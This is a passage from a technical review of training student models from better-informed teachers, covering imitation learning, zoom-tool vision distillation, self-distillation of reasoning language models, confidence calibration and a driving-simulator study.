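Instead of copying the teacher's action, a student can learn from the teacher's estimate of the future reward for each action. Drew Bagnell notes in lecture slides, also titled *Learning by Cheating*, that on-policy training of this kind approximates QMDP and fails when the student has to explore deliberately. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, reach a similar result for robots trained in unknown terrain by a teacher that has the full map. The trained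 student behaves as if it drew possible maps from its belief and ran the teacher on them. The teacher already has the map in each of these imagined runs, so it never looks around to find out which map is right.

### Students that find out anyway

Despite this flaw, Sutton and Barto say in their teaching slides that QMDP can work surprisingly well in many cases. It has a good chance of working well when the agent's ordinary actions also give it information.

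In an example from Bagnell's slides, the teacher knows which of five doors is correct and always opens it. The student learns only whether the door it just opened was the right one. In one run, a student trained with DAgger opened doors 1, 0, 2 and 3, then found the correct door, 4, and kept opening it. This looks like a search, although the teacher never demonstrated one, because each failure ruled out a door and the student moved on to those that remained. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) describes the same pattern in a more general setting, where the student makes mistakes early in an episode and imitates the teacher better as its history grows.

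This works because opening a wrong door does little harm and the student can try again. But in the three-action game the first guess ends it, and at the van a wrong guess may kill someone.

A teacher can also demonstrate looking when looking is the task itself. Choudhury and colleagues trained robots to map their surroundings with limited fuel. The teacher chose the viewpoints that would uncover the most, and the students learned to choose good viewpoints too. The researchers proved that such students perform close to optimally if the value of further measurements diminishes in a suitable way. But the teacher never takes a measurement to decide where to go next, because it already has the map.

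### A teacher with a magnified view

Many language models that process images can call a zoom tool, which makes it easy to count how often they look. A question about a distant sign may depend on a tiny part of a large photograph. In privileged vision distillation, the student answers from the whole photograph, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives an enlarged crop of the part that holds the evidence. In the training examples of Dai and colleagues, the evidence filled a median of 1.1% of the student's visual tokens (the pieces into which the model divides an image) and 68% of the teacher's. Before distillation, the crop alone raised the model's accuracy on forced-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%. Developers of these methods hoped the student would learn to read such details in a single pass, without zooming.

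Dai and colleagues examined four released students, Vision-OPD, VAD, OPD-Aha and OPD-V, all based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. Distillation had raised their average accuracy on six tests of fine visual detail from 70.5% to between 76.8% and 80.5%. It had also changed the students in other ways.

One test used 815 questions about images, each worded once as a true claim and once as a false one. The students agreed with false claims 14 to 28 points more often than the base model did, and with true claims 14 to 24 points more often. Their accuracy across both wordings fell by 0.1 to 2.3 points. They had become more likely to say yes, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers also asked 80 questions about objects in a picture without supplying a picture. The 4B base model said yes 2.8% of the time, while the released students said yes between 32% and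 93% of the time.

The table includes LEAP, the remedy Dai and colleagues propose, and two students they trained themselves. "Abstains" is the share of 200 questions that a model declined to answer after the researchers masked the evidence.

| Model (4B) | Agrees with false claims | Abstains | Uses zoom tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.1% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Vision-OPD | 52.5% | 49.0% | 49.7% |
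| VAD | 61.0% | 29.0% | 58.7% |
| OPD-Aha | 49.2% | 28.5% | 22.8% |
| OPD-V | 62.8% | 30.5% | 7.1% |
| Own student, plain crop teacher | 43.7% | 58.5% | 48.3% |
| Own student, contrastive teacher | 47.6% | 39.5% | 13.0% |
| LEAP | 45.3% | 38.5% | 87.3% |

Policy averaging explains part of this. If a true and a false claim differ only in a detail too small for the student to make out, the student has to give both the same probability of "yes", and anything that raises it for one raises it for the other. Because the teacher can see the evidence, it rarely abstains, so the student learns to commit to an answer too. But averaging does not explain why the students lean towards "yes" rather than "no".

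Which questions a model zooms on matters more than the fall in zooming, because a model that zooms on every question, as the base model does, is not choosing well either. Dai and colleagues paired questions that a model would get wrong without zooming with questions it would get right without zooming, and measured how often the model was more inclined to zoom on the first kind. The base model scored 56%, where chance is 50%, and the released students scored 44% to 47%, so the students were slightly more inclined to zoom when they did not need to.

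The students could still find the evidence. When the researchers forced a zoom, 74% to 76% of the students' boxes contained the evidence's centre, about the same as for the base model. But the students could no longer make good use of what they found. On four of the tests, access to the zoom tool raised the base model's accuracy by 4.2 points and lowered the students' by 2.3 to 7.4 points. Even with a forced first zoom, the students scored 0.9 to 3.2 points lower than they did without the tool.

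### The researchers' own replication

The four released students came from different training methods, so Dai and colleagues also distilled Qwen3.5-4B themselves. With a plain crop teacher, agreement with false claims rose by 8.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 12.3), and zooming fell to 48.3% of questions. They then tried a contrastive target, taken from OPD-Aha, which exaggerates whatever the crop adds to the teacher's answer. If $p^+$ is the teacher's distribution with the crop and $p^0$ its distribution with a blank image in place of the crop, the target is

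$$T(y) \propto p^+(y) \left(\frac{p^+(y)}{p^0(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the teacher assigns red and blue equal probability when the image is blank, and assigns red 60% when it sees the crop. With $\beta = 4$, the value used for the 4B model, the target assigns red 88%. This teacher produced a much more accurate student, but the student's agreement with false claims rose by 12.5 points and its zooming fell to 13.0%. A sharper target may simply give the student a more confident answer to copy.

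The zero-weight argument shows that imitation cannot teach an agent to look, but it does not fully account for the lost zooming. The base model already used the zoom tool, and the distillation prompts in the replication did not offer it, so no teacher ever marked a zoom call as wrong. Dai and colleagues attribute the loss to the model using the same weights with and without the tool, so that practice at answering directly carries over to prompts that do offer it. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

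### Rewarding the look itself

LEAP (Learning to Equalize Access to the Privileged View) treats each answer as three decisions and trains each one with its own signal.

1. **When to look.** The student answers each training question four times without zooming. The training program then raises the probability of zooming on questions where the student fails more often than that probability would suggest, and lowers it on the others. The adjustments in each batch sum to zero, so this signal teaches which questions to inspect first and leaves the overall amount of zooming to a threshold set later.
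2. **Where to look.** The student proposes four zooms on the unmarked image. Each one earns a reward for its overlap with the box from which the teacher's crop came.
3. **What to answer.** The student learns from the contrastive teacher. During this part of training, a red box on the full image marks the evidence, so that the student can practise reading details before it has learned to find them.

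The reward for a zoom is

$$R = \frac{\text{area of } (b \cap b^*)}{\text{area of } (b \cup b^*)} - 0.05\,(n - 1)$$

where $b$ is the student's box, $b^*$ is the evidence box and $n$ is the number of tool calls. A box that contains all the evidence but is twice as large as necessary earns 0.5. If the student proposes several boxes, the best one counts, and an unusable call earns −0.5. The evidence box is privileged information too. Other distillation methods use it mainly to prepare the teacher's input, whereas LEAP also puts it in the reward, where it can favour an action that the teacher never takes.

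Rewarding the student for correct answers worked badly because the student still has the full image after zooming and can answer correctly even if it zoomed in on the wrong place. On ZoomBench, a test with very small details, a student trained this way had missed the evidence when zooming in more than half of the cases it answered correctly, compared with 18% for a student trained with the overlap reward.

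When deployed, the student zooms if its inclination to zoom exceeds the threshold, then answers from both the full image and the enlarged view. The researchers set the threshold so that the student would zoom on 90% of a held-out sample. LEAP's 4B model averaged 82.2% on the six tests, compared with 76.8% for Vision-OPD and 80.5% for OPD-Aha. Four training runs with different random seeds scored between 82.1% and 82.6%. At 9 billion parameters, LEAP's lead over OPD-Aha was only 0.8 points.

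The gain was largest on ZoomBench, where the 4B model scored 69.6% and Vision-OPD 59.8%. LEAP scored 69.5% when given the true evidence crop instead of its own zooms, so its zooms were as useful as the privileged view. Replacing its zooms with random crops lowered its score by 7.9 points. On four of the tests, LEAP took 3.3 times as long per question as a single pass of the base model.

Most of the improvement in the average came from the contrastive teacher and from zooming at test time. A student trained with that teacher alone, and given the same zooming procedure, averaged 81.9%. Training the student on when and where to look added only 0.4 points to the average, though it added 3.3 on ZoomBench. It had a larger effect on behaviour. When the model could choose whether to call its ordinary zoom tool, training only on where to look brought its zooming rate to 33%, training only on when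 to look left it at 2%, and training on both raised it to 87%. The signal for when to look teaches an order of priority but no overall rate, which helps explain the 2%. It is unclear why training on both restores zooming so strongly. LEAP also agreed with false claims less often than any of the released students, but its rate was still 10 points higher than the base model's.

### When there is nothing to find

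LEAP works because the teacher's crop comes from the student's own image, so the student can reproduce the teacher's better view exactly with one zoom. The evidence box also lets the training program check, without further labelling, whether the student looked in the right place. Extra reasoning could not replace the zoom, because text the student writes from a blurred impression of the image adds no information about it.

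A similar approach could work at the van. The car can get the missing information by creeping forward, and a simulator can identify which hidden spot matters, so it could reward the car for bringing that spot into view. The car would also have to learn when the view is worth the delay and risk, which are much greater than for a zoom.

The student has no way to obtain many kinds of privileged information. In the Python example, the model cannot tell from the request that $n$ should be left out. If it can ask the user, training could reward good questions, as LEAP rewards good zooms. If it can't ask, rewarding it for searching would waste effort. The same is true in Poisoned Doors, where no safe action reveals which door has the 2.

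A student in this position should say when it lacks the evidence to answer, but LEAP does not train it to do so. Every training question comes with a region that contains the evidence, so none of the three signals rewards the student for saying that the evidence is missing. When the evidence was masked, the LEAP-trained model declined to answer about half as often as the model it started from.

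## Confidence copied from a teacher that knows the answer

Distillation from a better-informed teacher made vision models more likely to say yes and less likely to decline to answer. Language models that reason in text change in a similar way, partly because of policy averaging. Suppose a student can narrow an answer down to 14 or 9 but can't tell which. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it writes "The answer is 14" for half of such problems and "The answer is 9" for the other half. Averaging correctly splits the student's probability evenly between the two numbers. But the teacher never hedges, so the student learns not to hedge either. It states one of the two numbers as fact and is wrong half the time.

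Leo Gao made a similar argument about human authors in a 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model can become miscalibrated when the people it imitates know more than it does. For example, a historian gives the date of a battle without writing "probably", and a model that imitates historians learns to leave the word out even for dates it doesn't know. In self-distillation, the teacher and student start as the same model, so any difference in their confidence at first comes only from the prompt.

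### Fewer words of doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prompt affects how often a model expresses doubt. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and chose 100 math problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied what the prompt contained and counted how often the model used ten words that usually signal doubt: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

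| Prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and full solution, including its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |
| Problem and solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and an answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |

With the full solution in the prompt, answers became seven times shorter, and doubt words fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

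Knowing the answer accounts for surprisingly little of this drop in expressed doubt. Giving the model the solution without its chain of thought, a write-up of about 640 tokens, raised accuracy to 78%, but the model still used nearly as many words of doubt as before. The doubt mostly disappeared when the model had a complete line of reasoning to follow. Asking for as much uncertainty as possible, with the full solution in the prompt, restored little of it, raising the count of these words only from 8.8 to 31.4.

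### What students lost

To test whether this change in style matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set from the problems alone and the other with the full solutions in view. On AIME24, a contest of thirty hard problems, the original model scored 54.8%. It scored 51.0% after training on the unguided answers and 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. On MATH500, a much easier test, the corresponding scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. The guided answers were also about a sixth as long as the unguided ones, so the loss of doubt, the loss of length, or both could have caused the drop. Either way, the results show that filtering training data for correct answers is not enough to make it safe to imitate.

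On-policy training did not prevent the damage. Kim and colleagues compared SDPO, using a teacher frozen at the initial weights, with GRPO, which uses no teacher. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions lowered it by about 40% in relative terms. The drop was 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, both with thinking mode on. The damage was milder when the teacher saw only the short write-up. Letting the teacher slowly follow the student made the damage worse, probably because the teacher then grew more confident as the student did.

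One AIME24 problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The first condition makes each column's two digits add up to 9, and the second makes the top row's digits add up to 8, which leaves 45 ways. The GRPO-trained model found all 45 and checked them against the example in the question. The SDPO-trained model worked out both conditions, but then counted ten options for each column and answered 1,000 without going back to the sum of 8.

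The change affected the model's token probabilities as well as its wording. Kim and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. SDPO lowered the DeepSeek model's average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it slightly, to 0.401. Entropy does not always reveal the problem, though. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which a self-distilled Qwen3-8B had higher entropy than its GRPO-trained counterpart but solved problems in fewer distinct ways. Its average score rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

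### Why "wait" loses probability

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, traced the loss of doubt to the training signal for individual tokens. Let $x$ be the problem, $y^*$ the solution and $\hat{y}_n$ the token that the student wrote at position $n$. Teacher and student share their weights in this analysis, so one model $p$ supplies both probabilities in the ratio

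$$u_n = \log \frac{p(\hat{y}_n \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n})}{p(\hat{y}_n \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})}$$

$u_n$ is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive if the solution makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. If the solution lowers the probability of "wait" from 20% to 2%, $u_n$ is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. If the solution raises the probability of "holds" from 10% to 40%, $u_n$ is about 1.4.

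A training step that reduces the reverse KL divergence at one position moves the student's weights in the direction

$$-\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\, u(v)\, \nabla \log p_S(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and the teacher $p_T$ stays fixed during the step. The same formula describes reinforcement learning with a reward of $u(v)$ for writing token $v$, so self-distillation in effect pays the student for tokens that the solution makes more likely and fines it for the others. By Bayes' rule, $u_n$ also measures how much the token raises the probability of the solution itself. A student can therefore earn reward by writing as if the solution were already on the page.

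Shen and colleagues examined a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to contest problems and found large positive values for words such as "given", "assign" and "holds", and large negative ones for "wait", "let", "maybe" and "alternatively". Some tokens scored below −20, meaning the solution made them hundreds of millions of times less likely. Other measures of divergence change the size of the reward but keep the tokens in the same order, so a different loss function would not remove the penalty on "wait".

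Kim and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The KL divergence between student and teacher averaged 0.076 over all common tokens, but was up to 6.8 times as high for "hmm" and up to 3.8 times as high for "wait". Robert and Qader suggest that the mutual-information account could predict which kinds of privileged information will do the most harm, but they know of no study that has tested this.

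### Is the doubt useful?

Words like "wait" can help a model recover from mistakes, so losing them may do harm. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) took failed solutions from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points, and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before the model continued. This rescued about 15% of the failures, even though the sentence did not identify the error. When they cut solutions at 90% of their length and inserted nothing, almost none recovered.

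When four reasoning models doubted their reasoning without a visible error, the reasoning was wrong only about a quarter of the time. But a wrong step often leads to more steps that look fine, and then only an unprompted check will expose it. A teacher with the solution in its prompt gains nothing from such checks, so training the student to match its probabilities discourages all of them, including those that would catch an error.

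In their study of self-distillation, Kim and colleagues tested whether suppressing doubt words lowers accuracy. They trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but penalised the ten doubt words wherever they appeared, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than they had under SDPO. They suggest the drop was smaller because the model could still express doubt in many other ways. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt words can lower accuracy. But penalising any common word in correct solutions might lower it somewhat, and a matching penalty on ten neutral words would show by how much.

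Shen and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, subtracting a version of the self-distillation signal in GRPO training so that tokens such as "wait" earned a bonus. They capped the bonus and turned the reversed signal off when the teacher's entropy fell too low. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five math tests with GRPO alone, 30.6% with the usual signal added and 65.7% with the reversed one. The order was the same for all five models they trained, although the reversed signal's lead over GRPO ranged from 2.1 to 11.5 points. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint. The results show that the usual signal pushes models in the wrong direction for this kind of reasoning, but the reversed signal also encourages exploration in general, which may account for part of the gain.

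### Why chemistry was different

Self-distillation had worked well on chemistry questions, where SDPO made answers much shorter and raised scores faster than GRPO did. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the chemistry and math results to how varied the tasks are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six kinds, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same six kinds. Their math training set has about 14,000 different problems, and they tested the models on contests with unfamiliar problems.

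To check this explanation within one subject, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 math problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On AIME24 and MATH500, SDPO lowered scores most when it had trained on the fewest problems, and even with the full training set the model stayed below its starting level. Developers who test a model only on the kind of task it trained on could therefore see better scores and shorter answers but miss losses on other tasks.

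### Reasoning models and instruction-tuned models

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) asked whether the harm depends on the type of model. They compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, which have learned to follow requests but do not write a long chain of thought before answering. Using OPSD with reference solutions, they trained some models on OpenThoughts, a set of math problems, and others on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each score below is an average over three math contests and, for the models trained on Countdown, a Countdown test.

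| Model | Type | Training set | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 37.2% | 30.8% | −9.5 to −3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 59.1% | 53.4% | −8.8 to −2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9.0 to −2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 72.0% | 68.3% | −6.5 to −1.0 |
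| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 61.2% | 60.4% | −2.8 to +1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Reasoning | Countdown | 77.6% | 76.5% | −2.6 to +0.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | Countdown | 67.9% | 69.5% | +0.4 to +3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Instruction-tuned | Countdown | 55.3% | 55.9% | −0.9 to +2.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Countdown | 48.8% | 49.4% | −0.9 to +2.0 |

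Robert and Qader summarise this as harm to reasoning models and help for instruction-tuned ones. The table supports the claim of harm, at least for OpenThoughts, but the evidence of help is much weaker. Both instruction-tuned models gained 0.6 points in the average, with intervals that include zero, and only a reasoning model clearly improved on that measure. The instruction-tuned models' clear gains were on Countdown itself. The OpenThoughts comparison, where the harm appeared, included no instruction-tuned models. An instruction-tuned OLMo model also fell below its starting scores under SDPO in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

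There is better evidence that the solution in the teacher's prompt causes the harm. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. When the teacher saw only the problem, the student's average score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher also saw the solution, the score fell to 35.0%. Both students' practice answers were capped at 4,096 tokens, so the cap alone cannot explain the fall. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the whole solution, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' experiments on varying the prompt.

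The damage appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they matched the originals or fell behind, because the originals kept improving as the limit rose. The teacher also wrote short answers, but it could do so and remain accurate because it had the solution. Its students learned to write shorter answers without gaining the teacher's accuracy.

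Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at positions they call forks, where even the most likely next token has a probability below 25%. Adding the full solution to the prompt cut the median share of forks in a reasoning model's text from 8.3% to 3.5%, but the share stayed near 6% in an instruction-tuned model's text. In one solution that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a log-ratio of −12.7. After training with the informed larger teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.9, while training with the uninformed teacher barely changed the rate.

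Across the five models trained on OpenThoughts, however, the rate of backtracking words fell by only 2% and that of hedging words by 4%. Answers became about a fifth shorter. Such small drops in doubt words are unlikely to explain the whole loss, and Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose OPSD raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on the same three contests by more than five points. One difference is that their student practised with thinking mode off while the teacher had it on, so the student could pick up some of the teacher's longer reasoning. When Kim and colleagues reproduced this, scores rose at first and later declined. With thinking mode on for both, scores fell from the start. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-4B's average score barely changed (59.0% compared with 59.1%) when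 the model trained with thinking mode off and was tested with it on. They also note that newer versions of OPSD switch off the training signal on deliberation words to keep training stable.

Later work has mostly added to the doubts about showing the teacher a solution. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) reports that a solution in the prompt made even a stronger teacher less useful, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studied ten models and found, as Kaur and colleagues did, that instruction-tuned and reasoning models respond differently. It suggests that a known answer can act as an instruction to reconsider the student's reasoning.

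*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether an informed teacher gives better advice. It started from points where an attempt had gone wrong and compared continuations chosen by the student with those chosen by the same model when it could see the solution. The informed choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They made little difference at 4 billion parameters (from 73.7% to 74.3%) or 8 billion (from 80.5% to 79.3%).

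### Three propositions about stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number, for example by ending an answer with "Confidence: 0.85". Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that distillation from an informed teacher makes this number too high. A calibrated student should report $\mu(x)$, the probability that it answers question $x$ correctly. The teacher also sees privileged information $z$, and its probability of answering correctly is $\mu_T(x, z)$.

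The paper's first proposition, on the information gap, is that if $z$ contains any information about correctness that $x$ does not, no function of $x$ alone can always equal $\mu_T(x, z)$. The best prediction, measured by squared error, is $\mu(x)$, and its remaining error is the variance of $\mu_T$ among cases with the same $x$. If the informed probability is 100% in half of these cases and 0% in the other half, the student's best prediction is 50%. This proves that the student cannot copy the teacher's confidence exactly, but it does not imply that the student will be overconfident, because the best available copy is perfectly calibrated.

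The next proposition is about entropy. With $A$ for the answer text and $I$ for mutual information,

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

so an informed teacher is on average less spread out over possible answers than an uninformed one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation forces the student to become equally concentrated. Whether it does depends on the loss. Under forward KL the student learns the average of the teacher's distributions, which can be spread out even if each of them is sharp. Under reverse KL, the loss they analyse, the best student is proportional to a geometric mean:

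$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_z \Pr(z \mid x) \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid x, z)\Big)$$

Suppose the chance of a pedestrian at the van is 57%, and the teacher gives the right action a probability of 99%. A student trained with forward KL then brakes 57% of the time, and one trained with reverse KL brakes 66% of the time. If the teacher's probability is 99.99%, the reverse-KL student brakes almost 80% of the time. So reverse KL exaggerates the probability of whichever option is already more likely, and it does so more when the teacher is more certain.

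The remaining proposition, on selection, gives the most direct reason to expect overconfidence. Developers choose privileged information because it helps, so the teacher is on average more likely than the student to succeed in training. A confidence target based on the teacher's chance of success is therefore too high for the student. The short proof assumes that the information helps and then averages over questions.

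It is less certain that this result applies to a real training run. In on-policy training, the teacher scores the student's own answer. If it compared a wrong answer with the solution, it could give that answer low confidence, and the student might then learn to be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues say that the teacher's confidence instead clusters near 1. But the example in the teacher's prompt also includes a confidence score near 1, so the teacher may partly be repeating that number. The propositions also let $z$ vary while the question stays the same. A math problem determines its answer, so for math problems the propositions apply only loosely, to groups of problems that the student cannot tell apart.

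### Did the overconfidence gap grow?

Zhang and colleagues measured the confidence that two models stated on science questions and on tasks that require calling software tools. They used SDPO and Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher sees an expert demonstration. The table gives the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) in percentage points. The last two columns show each method with their remedy, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), applied.

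| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDPO | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 | −11.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, tools | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |

The researchers write that SDFT and SDPO widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the gap shrinks in all eight of their comparisons. Average confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose more. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. Confidence had only 10.3 points left to rise, so an 18.1-point gain in accuracy had to narrow the gap.

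The average gap is therefore a poor test of whether a student has become too sure of its mistakes. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B's average confidence in its wrong science answers must have been at least 94%, even if its confidence in every correct answer was 100%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 85% before training. These minimums do not prove that confidence in wrong answers rose, but they show that the model's confidence after training does little to help a user spot a wrong answer.

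Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B on tool tasks, this share fell from 39.6% to 8.5% under SDFT. Because average confidence was 99.6%, most comparisons were probably ties, which count as failures. OLMo's share on science questions also fell, from 48.8% to 39.7%, but the share rose in the other two cases. Distillation can therefore remove the information in a model's stated confidence, but it doesn't always.

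### The student's own success rate as the target

CaOPD replaces the teacher's confidence with a measurement of how often the student succeeds.

1. The student answers a training question several times without privileged information, and a program checks the answers. The share that is correct estimates $\mu(x)$. If three of eight answers are right, the estimate is 0.375.
2. The student writes an answer with a confidence score. The training program replaces that score with the estimate, and does the same to the score in the teacher's prompt.
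3. Distillation then continues as usual on the edited text.

SDPO already generates several answers per question, so the estimate adds little computation there, and about eight answers were enough. For Qwen3-8B on tool tasks, CaOPD reduced the SDFT gap from 32.0 points to −0.7, and accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%. The share of comparisons in which the correct answer had higher confidence rose from 8.5% to 55.5%. On science questions, CaOPD with SDPO reached 80.3% accuracy, almost the same as SDPO alone. Two reinforcement-learning methods that reward calibrated confidence reached 65.8% and 61.6%.

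The gap can be near zero even when errors are large, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error avoids this by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For the student with the gap of −0.7 points, this error was 22.8 points, down from 32.1. For Qwen3-8B trained on tool tasks and tested on chemistry, it was 35.8 points with CaOPD and 59.9 without.

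The target is also the same for every answer to a question, so it can teach a student which questions are hard but not which of its answers to a hard question are wrong. And CaOPD changes only the confidence score. The student still learns the reasoning before the score from a teacher that has the solution, so words such as "wait" are still penalized. A student trained this way could solve a problem without checking its steps and then correctly report a confidence of 0.4.

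## Shortcuts and hidden dependencies in the student

A student never receives the privileged information, so its actions cannot depend on that information directly. For a student with history $h$ and a hidden state $s$,

$$\Pr(a, s \mid h) = \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h)\,\Pr(s \mid h)$$

The hidden state can affect what the student does next only through the student's history. If the student brakes more often when a pedestrian stands behind a van, something in its history must also be different, such as a moving shadow.

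The student learned how to respond to its history from a teacher that knew more. This can make the student depend in four different ways on what the teacher knew.

| Dependency | Example at the van | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the state from evidence | The student brakes because a shadow moves | Works as long as moving shadows still mean people |
| Relying on a cue that holds only in training | The simulator hid pedestrians only behind white vans, so the student brakes for white vans | Fails when the colour no longer matters |
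| Treating its own action as evidence of what the teacher knew | The student guesses, drives on, and then acts as if the road must be clear | Fails even if the world is exactly like the simulator |
| Speaking as if it had the information | The student reports a pedestrian it has no sign of | Misleads anyone who relies on the report |

### Inferring the state from evidence

Designers usually hope for this kind of dependency, and some train for it explicitly. In *GenPO++* (2026), a robot hand learns to work with a nut and bolt. The teacher uses an embedding $z_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the privileged state. The student receives only joint positions and joint targets, with a history of 30 frames, and learns to predict both the teacher's action and the embedding by minimising

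$$\lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert^2$$

where the hats mark the student's predictions. The joint readings can reveal a good deal, because a joint that lags behind its target shows that something is resisting it. *PTLD* (2026) follows a similar recipe for robots with a sense of touch. In both, the student acts during training and the teacher supplies the targets, as in DAgger.

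Robert and Qader suggest ranking privileged information by how much it presupposes the solution. They contrast self-distillation with RMA, a method for legged robots in which the student never copies the privileged information. Ground friction is relatively safe because it affects how the robot moves, so the student can estimate it from its own movements. A worked solution is riskier because the student can reconstruct it only by solving the problem, and may memorise it instead.

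Predicting embeddings can cause a problem similar to policy averaging. If half the nuts are tight and half are loose, the student's best prediction before the hand moves is halfway between the two embeddings, a point that may not correspond to any real nut.

### A teacher limited to what the student can perceive

When a teacher brakes for a pedestrian whom the student cannot see, the student can lower its loss by linking the braking to any visible feature that happened to coincide with it. If no visible feature did, the student learns to brake at random. In both cases, the simplest remedy is to use a teacher that reacts only to what the student could perceive.

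Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tried this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The original teacher, PDM-Lite, is a set of hand-written rules that uses the exact position and motion of every road user. It braked for pedestrians and vehicles that the student's sensors could not pick up. It could also pass very close to other vehicles because it knew their exact velocities, which the student had to estimate. The researchers changed its rules in several ways:

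- It ignores road users outside the student's camera view, with an allowance for their size, the weather and the time of day.
- It obeys only traffic lights that the camera can see, and caps its speed at the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.
- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, even when their exact velocities imply no collision.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and at unprotected turns it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

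They then trained the same student, TFv5, on the same amount of driving from each teacher. TFv5 drives from camera and lidar data. The main measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The table also includes two later changes to the student. Each score is an average over three training runs.

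| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Limited teacher | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Limited teacher, target point enters earlier | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
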